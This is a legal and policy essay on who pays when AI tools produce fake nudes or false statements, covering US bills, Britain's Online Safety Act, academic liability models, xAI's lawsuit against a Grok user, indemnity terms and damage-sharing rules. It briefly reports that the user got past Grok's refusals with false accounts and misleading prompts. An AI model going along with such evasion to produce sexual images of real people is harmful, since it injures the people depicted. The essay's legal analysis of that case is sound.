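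The bill defines a *deployer* as anyone who uses or operates a system, even for personal purposes, which includes the man. He would be liable as if he were a developer if he intentionally misused the system contrary to its intended use. A use that the developer intended does not count as misuse, so a customer who uses a nudification app as advertised to make a fake nude of a stranger would escape liability under this bill, although the app's developer would not. The colleague would have to sue the man under other laws. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 but which had not become law by August, would give her a federal claim against individuals who knowingly produce or distribute such fakes.

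Under the strict rule, developers of downloadable models would not be liable for harm caused *solely* by a substantial modification, which the bill defines as one the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. This would protect them less than they might expect, because anyone who publishes an image model today can anticipate that somebody will retrain it on pornography.

Several smaller provisions seem to address problems in the Grok lawsuits. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive a user's rights, rule out a court or unreasonably limit their liability, which might invalidate clauses like X's that require plaintiffs to sue in Texas. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. Plaintiffs would have four years from discovering the harm and its cause, and minors would have longer. The US attorney general, state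 attorneys general, individuals and classes could all sue and recover lawyers' fees.

According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of their bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer could be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. If an American app runs on a foreign model whose maker ignores American courts, the victim could collect from the app, which could then pursue the maker. Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to accept legal papers, though the anonymous sites would presumably ignore this rule.

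Durbin argues that letting victims sue will make companies design for safety (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Hawley and Durbin's bill had not advanced past introduction as of 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). A similar Illinois bill, the *AI Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), went to a state Senate panel on AI and social media in February.

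### Bills on Section 230 and on duties for AI companies

The AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230. This is a serious omission because Section 230 can bar federal as well as state civil claims, and a defendant could argue that the two statutes are compatible if the Act's claims do not cover anything Section 230 already protects.

Some people think Section 230 does not protect generative AI services. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* treats this as generally acknowledged, which is too confident because no court has settled the question. A statement to the Senate Commerce Committee argues more carefully that the text already excludes the output of ChatGPT or Claude, but that Congress should say so before lower courts read the section too broadly, as they did when they followed *Zeran*. The statement credits a bill by Hawley and Durbin with making the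 exclusion clear. If that bill is the AI LEAD Act, its published text does not make the exclusion clear.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had earlier introduced the U.S. Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), which would have waived Section 230 protection for claims related to generative AI but lapsed with that Congress. A House bill introduced on 1 December 2025 goes further by also limiting protection for other content. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, summarises the bill on its page *Deepfake Liability Act* as excluding AI-generated content from Section 230 and letting platforms keep their protection for other content only if they meet a duty of care, including "a reasonable process for addressing cyberstalking and intimate privacy violations".

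This second part would make the safe harbour conditional on meeting a duty of care. A social network with a good process would keep its protection even if it missed the colleague's picture, while one that ignored complaints would lose it. The exclusion needs careful drafting. If it applies to the content rather than to the company that made it, a network could lose protection for a fake that someone else's model generated, but keep it for a stolen photograph that does equal harm.

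Other proposals would repeal Section 230 altogether. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, which would repeal it after two years and require AI developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered a resolution urging Congress to adopt a cross-party proposal with the same two-year period. Repeal would return forums and review sites to the position of Prodigy, which a court treated in 1995 as the publisher of its users' posts because it moderated them. That is a serious drawback if the aim is only to settle whether an AI provider or its user created an image.

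Newer drafts use "duty of care" to mean something else. In September 2026 senators were discussing a duty on AI companies to take reasonable steps against catastrophic risks, under which the commerce secretary would be able to ask for proof (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on the wording, such a law could remove Minnesota's ban on nudification without giving the colleague anything in its place. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, is less of a threat to her. Hujber reports that it would override only state laws on *developing* models and would preserve common-law claims and rules on use. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's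 draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers. But the draft concerns harm by AI agents, and an image editor that obeys one instruction may not count as an agent.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already imposes a duty of care on search services and on services where users can encounter one another's content. Since March 2025, these services have had to assess how people might use them to commit offences or spread illegal content, take proportionate measures to reduce those risks, and swiftly remove illegal content once they are aware of it. They must also try to prevent people from encountering material involving priority offences, such as sharing intimate images without consent.

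Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the risk assessment's findings and on the provider's size and capacity. A company that follows the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met its duty, so the Act combines a duty of care with a safe harbour. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to block the service. The person shown in the image cannot claim damages under the Act for a breach of these duties.

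The Act fits AI providers badly, because its drafters had social networks in mind. It applies to a chatbot if users can share its output on the same service or if it searches many websites. A chatbot that answers one person in private may fall outside it. During the Grok affair, Ofcom could investigate X but said it could not investigate how the standalone Grok app created illegal images. In February 2026 the government announced that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers. That would make a provider responsible for what its model produces even when nobody posts the result. The change would not help against the man's invented report of a theft, because libel is a civil wrong in England and the duties cover only criminal content.

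### Feng's model: a duty that starts with knowledge

Chuqi Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* proposes that, under German tort law, a general provider would usually have no duty to act on a particular output until it had reason to know of it. Under this proposal, the provider does not itself commit the wrong, because the system produced the content, but it is liable if it fails to act when it has a duty to do so. The duty is based on control and benefit, so whoever profits from running a system must manage the dangers it creates for others, as far as that is technically and economically reasonable.

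A provider has knowledge when it learns of a specific infringement, usually from a notice by the victim or a trusted organisation, or when the illegality was so apparent that it should have noticed. It must then keep the output from appearing again, including in substantially similar versions, but only where the infringement is manifest. Feng wants people, not the model, to make the final legal judgement, and does not want a provider to be worse off because of violations it finds through voluntary searches.

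Feng makes an exception for risky applications. In a Hangzhou case, a platform let users train and share add-on files that made an image model draw Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The base model could not reliably draw him, but it did so every time with the add-on, which other users could download. The court thought this justified a higher standard of care, so the platform could be liable without a notice. A site that shares an add-on trained on the colleague's face would be in the same position.

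This model works well for false statements, which a provider often cannot recognise until somebody complains. It is much weaker for fake nudes, because each victim's notice protects mainly that victim. The man's instruction was plainly unlawful, but if only software processed it and only human knowledge counts, the provider might not have known about it. Feng could answer that the provider *should* have known, but that would quickly lead to automatic checks on every request, which the model was meant to avoid. From 2 December 2026, the EU's ban on nudification tools requires safeguards against such pictures before anyone complains.

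Feng would exempt companies that sell model access to businesses, and those that release open models, even after a victim notifies them. Feng reasons that the business customer chooses how to use the model and can filter the results. That reasoning holds for a hospital, but not for an app that buys access to make fake nude images of people. The model supplier could easily cut that customer off but would have no duty to do so.

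### Proposals for shields

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies that would compete to certify AI developers. A developer could volunteer for certification by showing that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over its customers' misuse of its models. Developers that stayed out would keep their ordinary liability.

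Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing certifiers could try different methods. He suggests that safeguards might include monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to tricks that defeat filters. Developers could choose the most lenient certifier, which would lower standards. Ball proposes measures to prevent this, mainly government oversight of the certifiers.

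The plan mainly addresses physical harm and property loss, such as from cyberattacks, so a certifier might never test whether a model undresses people. Yet the shield covers tort claims over misuse, including the colleague's negligence claim. She would lose that claim against a certified provider unless the standard included her kind of harm. Consumer protection suits like Virginia's and Oregon's would survive, because the shield does not cover claims under other statutes. Developers of downloadable models may struggle to qualify, since Ball accepts that they often cannot monitor use and that users can remove their safeguards.

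The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Steptoe lists as introduced, would also use licensed private assessors. Very large developers would have to hire one, and Steptoe's summary mentions no protection from tort claims in return. The bill addresses catastrophic risks, so it is comparable only in its use of assessors.

The White House's national AI framework of March 2026 recommends that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Developers would not need certification to qualify for this shield. The framework would still allow general state laws that protect children, including laws against AI-made abuse images. It has no binding force unless Congress acts.

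Two terms make the scope of the recommendation unclear. "Penalise" clearly covers fines like Minnesota's but may not cover damages that a jury awards to a victim. "Third party's" implies that the user committed the wrong. If generating the image of the body is the provider's own act, a state that punishes the provider is punishing it for its own conduct. A court would have to decide who created the image, which is also disputed under Section 230.

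Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give some developers immunity from civil claims if they meet certain conditions. It concerns professionals who use AI in their work, such as doctors and lawyers, so it would hardly affect the colleague. It too had only been introduced by August.

The best argument against an early shield comes from experience with Section 230. The Institute for Family Studies' *Learning from Section 230* warns that a law deciding who may govern a young industry "often becomes the last major law", because it determines who has the power to resist corrections. This objection applies less to Ball's bargain than to the White House's, because a certificate can expire.

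| Proposal | Who owes what, and to whom | What ends or limits it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Developers owe a reasonably safe system to anyone it may harm | Substantial modification by others; four years from discovery | Attorneys general, individuals, classes |
| Deepfake Liability Act (US bill) | Platforms must run a reasonable process for victims of intimate abuse | Meeting the duty keeps Section 230 protection | Courts, when victims sue under other laws |
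| Online Safety Act (UK, in force) | Services must reduce the risk of illegal content for people in Britain | Following Ofcom's codes counts as compliance | Ofcom |
| Feng's model | Public-facing providers must stop a specific infringement for its victim | Mostly no duty before knowledge; business and open-model suppliers exempt | Victims, in German courts |
| Ball's plan | Certified developers owe a heightened standard of care, which a private body checks | Leaving the scheme ends the shield | Private bodies under government oversight |
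| White House framework | Developers owe states nothing for others' unlawful conduct | Exception for general child-protection laws | Courts, if Congress enacts it |

### Is a filter worth its cost?

Several of these proposals depend on what care is *reasonable*. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by its size (*L*). Courts rarely calculate this, but an example with invented numbers shows which facts matter.

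Suppose a large image service and a small developer are each considering a filter that blocks fake nudes of real people. One request in 10,000 is for such a picture, and the filter stops 95% of those. Of the users it stops, one in 50 would have posted the picture, and half of those would go to another tool instead. Each posted fake does $20,000 of harm. A company that builds its own filter pays $1 million a year plus a fifth of a cent per request. The filter also wrongly refuses one innocent request in 200, and each wrong refusal costs the customer or the company 50 cents.

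| | Large service | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 1 billion | 2 million |
| Requests for fake nudes | 100,000 | 200 |
| Posted fakes prevented, after users go elsewhere | 950 | 1.9 |
| Harm prevented | $19 million | $38,000 |
| Cost of building and running the filter | $3 million | about $1 million |
| Cost of wrong refusals | $2.5 million | $5,000 |

The large service is negligent without a filter, because $5.5 million of cost would prevent $19 million of harm. The small developer is not negligent for failing to build one, but its size does not excuse it from using a cheap one that others sell. If it can rent a filter for half a cent per request, it would pay $10,000 and lose $5,000 in wrong refusals to prevent $38,000 of harm. For a nudification site with the same 2 million requests, nearly all of them harmful, the profits lost by refusing those requests do not count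 as a cost of the filter.

Suppose the large service could tighten its filter to stop 99% of the requests, but would then wrongly refuse one innocent request in 50. The change would prevent 40 more fakes from being posted, avoiding $800,000 in harm, but the additional wrong refusals would cost $7.5 million. On these figures, negligence law would not require the change, although the women in those 40 pictures would suffer as much as the women in the other fakes.

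The estimate of 50 cents per wrong refusal is the easiest to attack. Someone whose beach photograph is refused can try again, but a breast cancer charity that the filter repeatedly refuses loses far more. The original filter stops being worthwhile once the average wrong refusal costs more than $3.20. The harm per picture is equally open to dispute. If only one stopped user in 500 would have posted the fake, the benefit falls to $1.9 million and the filter is no longer justified. The provider holds the data that would settle these questions, so a plaintiff needs access to its records.

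The test also assumes that the company pays for the harm it causes. If only one victim in twenty sues and wins, a $3 million filter saves the large service $1.9 million a year in damages, so a company that cared only about money would leave it out. This is a good reason for class actions, awards of lawyers' fees and regulators' fines. It is also a weakness of any proposal that leaves enforcement to individual victims.

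### Where the arguments are strongest

Feng notes that lawyers often call hosts the "cheapest cost avoiders", the parties who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The man who makes a fake image could prevent the harm most easily, by not making it. The law already forbids his conduct in many places, but it deters him poorly if he expects to remain anonymous. Among the companies, the AI provider can usually prevent the harm most easily, because it can see the photograph, the instruction and the result together and refuse once. After the picture spreads, several hosts and a search engine each have to find it. The provider loses this advantage when he runs a downloadable model at home, and the advantage is small when the harmful output is text.

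A duty to design against fake nudes is much easier to defend, both under the First Amendment and in principle, than a duty to design against lies. A filter can recognise a naked body with some accuracy, but it cannot determine whether an accusation is true. A provider that refused every accusation against a named person would block journalists, complainants and novelists. For lies, the better rule is a duty that begins when someone complains. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act say in its findings that it works "without implicating expressive speech", but the bill covers reputational injury from any AI system, including chatbots, and that finding will not stop a defendant from raising a constitutional defence.

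None of these proposals makes a company liable for refusing too much. The British Act does require services to consider freedom of expression when they choose their measures. Ball's certifiers could similarly measure wrong refusals as well as harmful outputs, which would also give courts real figures instead of invented ones.

Causation is the provider's best defence. Courts have often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the link between an earlier careless act and the injury. The Second Restatement of Torts limits this defence: if the likelihood of the crime is what made the conduct careless, the crime does not excuse the careless party. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' doors without locks can still be liable for a burglary. The reason to filter requests for nudes is that some people will make them, so the user's intent should not by itself free a provider that had no filter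 from liability.

The provider can still argue that the user would have found another service. The calculation accounts for this by halving the benefit, but a court has to decide what one particular user would have done. If he tried three services and only the third complied, his history supports this defence for the two that refused and weakens it for the third, which made the picture that injured the victim. Courts should be wary of letting each careless provider escape liability by pointing to the others, because then no provider would be liable in a market full of bad tools. The provider has a stronger defence if the user got past a sound filter after fifty attempts, because reasonable care would not have stopped him.

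## xAI's lawsuit against a user: who bears the cost in the end

xAI has used the argument that a user got past its safeguards to sue the user. On 14 July 2026 it brought a case in a Texas federal court against Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, called it one of the first suits by an AI company against a user over explicit material. The closest precedent, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026), is a 2024 suit by Microsoft against a group that it accused of stealing access keys to its image generator. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything. xAI's case is that he typed requests into Grok until it gave him what he wanted.

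### What xAI claims

xAI alleges that Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and had Grok turn them into sexual images. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that he allegedly used two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, and that Grok often refused him. The company says he opened accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts to get round its safeguards.

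xAI is suing Harwood for breach of contract, because its terms forbid users to undress real people or sexualise children. It seeks a declaration that he broke the terms, unspecified damages and a permanent ban from Grok (Quartz, 2026). xAI also wants him to pay its reasonable costs of defending any lawsuit his victims bring, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). The criminal case in South Carolina, where police arrested Harwood and three other men, is separate. The court does not appear to have ruled in xAI's suit by early December 2026.

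The ban is the easiest of these to justify. xAI can close an account itself, but a man who uses false names can open another, and a court can punish him for doing so if it has banned him. The damages will be harder to prove. xAI says Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage", but Grok had produced millions of sexualised images by mid-January, and it would be hard to show how much one man's private pictures added to the scandal. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* found no sign that any of Harwood's victims had sued xAI, so for now he has no legal costs to reimburse.

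Some of xAI's allegations could also help a victim who sued the company. If the dates are right, Harwood was still making images a month after xAI announced the blocks in mid-January. xAI presents Grok's repeated refusals as proof that its safeguards worked, but repeated requests for sexual pictures of children are also a strong reason to suspend an account.

### The critics' reading

Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users, not platforms, should answer for what users do, but he objects to this suit because xAI's complaint leaves out the company's own part in building and promoting the function. Deepfake Watch points out that xAI sued about a week after lawyers for the Tennessee teenagers had expanded their case against it, and that a defendant as unsympathetic as Harwood helps the company. xAI's position had not changed since the winter. Ars Technica's *X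 blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X responded to the outcry in early January by blaming users and threatening to suspend them.

In its complaint, xAI says that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. The plaintiffs in the teenagers' case allege that one of these reports, on the man accused of altering his stepdaughter's photograph, contained only the original, innocent picture. They also allege that xAI did not answer when investigators asked for the generated images and the data that would have identified him. If that is true, the number of reports is a poor measure of how useful they were.

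The critics are probably right about the motive, but a company with a bad motive can still have a good claim. Suing Harwood is also consistent with the victims' claims against xAI, since several people can be liable for the same injury and a company that pays a victim may then try to recover the money from the user. xAI argues more ambitiously that Grok is a "neutral tool, subject to user control". If courts accepted that description in the other cases, it would support the Section 230 argument that the user alone creates the picture. A judgment against Harwood would do little to help xAI establish this, because it cannot bind victims who took no part in the case, and if he does not defend himself, the court can rule against him by default without examining who created what.

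### The promise to pay

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Under xAI's terms, each user must indemnify the company against all claims and legal costs "arising out of or in any way related to" their use of the service, including harm caused by outputs they generate or distribute. The clause does not reduce what the user owes when xAI is partly at fault. Read literally, it would make Harwood pay for a lawsuit about a filter that xAI had designed badly.

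If Texas law governs the contract, courts there will probably not read it so literally. Since 1987 the Texas Supreme Court has enforced an indemnity for a party's own negligence only if the contract expressly says so, and since 1993 it has also required the clause to be conspicuous. xAI calls its clause "clear and conspicuous", apparently to meet the later requirement. But the wording xAI quotes in its complaint never mentions the company's own negligence. In 1994 the same court held that a party who has not expressly agreed to cover the other party's negligence does not have to pay to defend it against a negligence claim. Grok's victims mostly allege negligence and defective design, so the clause may be useless to xAI in the suits where it most needs indemnity.

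Other AI companies use similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of six services, not including Grok, as of November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people separately answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and a colleague experienced with legal documents helped them resolve disagreements.

All six companies made users solely responsible for their inputs and outputs, including when a third party complains, and accepted no liability for either. None explained how users could control what the model produced. Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot take on this responsibility, because an output also depends on the model, hidden instructions that the company adds to each request, and filters that users cannot see.

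The objection is strong for someone who asks for something harmless and receives something unlawful, like the reporter who got topless videos of Taylor Swift from Grok without asking for them. It is much weaker for the man in the invented example, who got exactly the picture he ordered. But the terms treat both users alike. Masnick makes the related point that xAI's breach-of-contract argument in the Harwood case does not depend on a crime, so the company could use it against anyone who breaks any of its rules.

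### Why the terms do not bind the victim

A contract binds only the people who made it. The colleague never accepted the AI provider's terms, so the man's promise to be solely responsible does not reduce her claim against the company. It only affects which of the two wrongdoers reimburses the other after she has been paid. Under the GDPR, joint controllers may likewise agree among themselves who does what, but the victim can still assert her rights against any of them.

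Accepting the terms can still affect where a victim has to sue, which is the issue in xAI's Texas suit against Ashley St. Clair. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that she called this "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the court to dismiss the suit. Judge Reed O'Connor has both this case and Harwood's.

xAI told the San José court that three judges there had already enforced X's Texas clause, according to KQED, though the judge in the Grok class action did not follow them. Goldman told KQED that courts are inconsistent about whether updated terms bind existing users, and that much depends on the design of the screen where users accept them. Even a valid clause of this kind does not make a victim responsible for somebody else's picture.

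### When consumer law strikes the terms down

In the European Union, the clause may be unenforceable even against the user. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The Court of Justice held in *Aziz* (2013) that judges should compare the term with the rules that would apply without it, and ask whether a company dealing fairly could expect a consumer to accept it in an individual negotiation.

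Without an indemnity, a provider that has paid the victim can generally recover only the user's share of the damage. Under a clause like xAI's, the user would also pay the provider's share. A consumer would be very unlikely to agree to that in a real negotiation. A clause limited to harm that the user caused deliberately, by breaking a clear rule, would be much easier to defend.

Companies have good reason to draft the narrower version, because a court that finds a term unfair must normally disregard all of it and may not narrow it to make it fair. Even then, the provider should still be able to claim the user's share, since that right does not come from the contract. Pandit and colleagues call the terms they studied potentially unfair, and that caution is justified because they looked only at the documents and no court appears to have decided the point for an AI service. The directive protects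 only consumers, so a business that uses an image generator in its work could not rely on it.

### How several wrongdoers share one debt

Suppose the colleague wins against every defendant. How much she may collect from each can depend on which of two rules applies. Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Under what American lawyers call *several liability*, each owes her only the part that matches its own fault.

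Under joint and several liability, a defendant that has paid more than its share can bring a *contribution* claim against the others for their shares. Contribution is based on fault and usually comes from statute or case law, whereas an indemnity depends on what the parties agreed and can shift the entire loss, including lawyers' fees.

The GDPR uses joint and several liability. Under Article 82(4), when several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it, so that the victim receives effective compensation. Under Article 82(5), one that has paid in full can claim back the others' shares, according to their responsibility. The man counts as a controller because he published the picture to the world, which takes him outside the GDPR's exemption for household activities. Under the *Russmedia* ruling, a host can also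 be a controller.

The words "same processing" may cause difficulty, because altering a photograph and publishing the result could count as different operations. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU held that a shop which had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data later. An AI provider could likewise argue that it took part only in altering the photograph. That argument would be weak for an account like @grok, which altered and published the picture at once, and stronger for a service that returned it privately to the man. Even then, the provider would be liable for the damage that its own operation caused, and the colleague could reply that the later publication was a foreseeable part of that damage.

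Under the GDPR's preamble, a court hearing the case against all the defendants together may divide the compensation according to each one's responsibility, but only if the victim is still sure to be paid in full. A strict division would break that condition if one defendant could not pay its share.

### What the colleague receives if the man cannot pay

Suppose her damages are €100,000 and the court assigns 50% of the fault to the man, 25% to the AI provider, 15% to the social network that hosted the fake and 10% to the advertising network. If the man can pay, he ends up paying €50,000 under either rule, and the companies pay €25,000, €15,000 and €10,000. If he is bankrupt, the two rules produce very different results.

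Under joint and several liability, the colleague can demand the whole €100,000 from the AI provider. The provider recovers €15,000 from the host and €10,000 from the advertising network, but nothing from the man. If it has to absorb his share, it bears €75,000, three times its own share of €25,000. To avoid this, many legal systems, including Germany's, spread an uncollectable share among the remaining debtors in proportion to their own fault. The provider would then take on €25,000 of the man's €50,000, the host €15,000 and the advertising network €10,000, doubling what each pays. Article 82(5) does not cover debtors who cannot pay, so national law would presumably have to supply the rule.

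Under liability by share only, the companies pay €50,000 between them and the colleague loses the other half.

Suppose the safe harbour protects the host because it knew nothing of the picture until she complained and then removed it at once. The other companies generally can't claim contribution from a host that was never liable to her, so somebody else has to bear its 15%. A court may divide all the fault among the others, which gives the man about 58.8%, the AI provider 29.4% and the advertising network 11.8%. Or it may keep the host's 15% in the calculation although nobody can collect it, as some American states do with immune parties.

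In the table, the man pays nothing, and the amounts are in euros, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Rule | Colleague receives | AI provider pays | Host pays | Advertising network pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Host liable** | | | | |
| Joint and several, man's share spread among the companies | 100,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Joint and several, man's share stays with the AI provider that paid | 100,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
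| Share only | 50,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| **Host protected by a safe harbour** | | | | |
| Joint and several, man's share spread among the companies | 100,000 | 71,400 | 0 | 28,600 |
| Joint and several, man's share stays with the AI provider that paid | 100,000 | 88,200 | 0 | 11,800 |
| Share only, host's fault divided among the others | 41,200 | 29,400 | 0 | 11,800 |
| Share only, host's fault still counted | 35,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

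If each company owes only its own share, a safe harbour for the host therefore costs the colleague up to €15,000. Under joint and several liability, the other two companies pay that amount instead. In Europe the lower half of the table matters mainly for claims outside data protection, such as injury to her reputation, because under *Russmedia* a host cannot use the safe harbour to excuse a breach of the GDPR.

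If the police never find the man, the figures are the same as long as the court can assign half the fault to an unknown person. Texas allows a defendant to ask for this when the unknown person committed a crime. If the court divides fault only among the parties before it, the companies would owe €50,000, €30,000 and €20,000, even under a rule that makes each liable only for its own share. The colleague would then receive everything, €50,000 more than if the court had assigned the man half the fault.

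### Which rule applies in America

American states differ widely. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the whole sum only if it is more than 50% at fault. No company in the example comes close to that, so the colleague would receive at most half her damages. California makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses, but each owes only its own share for pain, distress and humiliation, which are most of what she suffered.

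A California appeal court applied that rule in 1991 to a man whom a stranger had attacked outside a bar. The jury had put 75% of the fault on the attacker and 20% on the bar, so the court held the bar liable for only 20% of the damages for pain and suffering. This result is awkward because the careless company's share shrinks as the crime gets worse, even though the company had a duty to prevent it. The Third Restatement of Torts, a more recent summary of American law, instead recommends that a defendant that failed to protect somebody against a deliberate wrong also be liable for the wrongdoer's share.

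Joint and several liability can be very harsh on minor participants. If the advertising network were the only company with assets that a court could reach, it would pay the full €100,000 for 10% of the fault. That is unjust to the network, but if each defendant owed only its own share, the colleague, who had no fault at all, would bear the shortfall. It seems better for the network to bear it, especially where it can spread the cost over its customers. The case for joint and several liability is strongest against an AI provider that left out a filter for blunt requests.

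### Who can pass the cost on

xAI's indemnity gives it the most extensive rights against the person least likely to have money. Such a clause is worth more between companies. If the AI provider bought advertisements on terms that made it indemnify the advertising network, it would also have to cover the network's €20,000 in the first row of the table, and its own bill would rise to €70,000.

Insurance may not cover these costs. Deepfake Watch reports that a Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers need not pay for its child-safety cases, because the claims arose from the company's deliberate design choices. An AI provider that knowingly left out a filter could lose its cover for the same reason. The man's household policy would almost certainly not pay either, because such policies usually exclude harm the policyholder intended.
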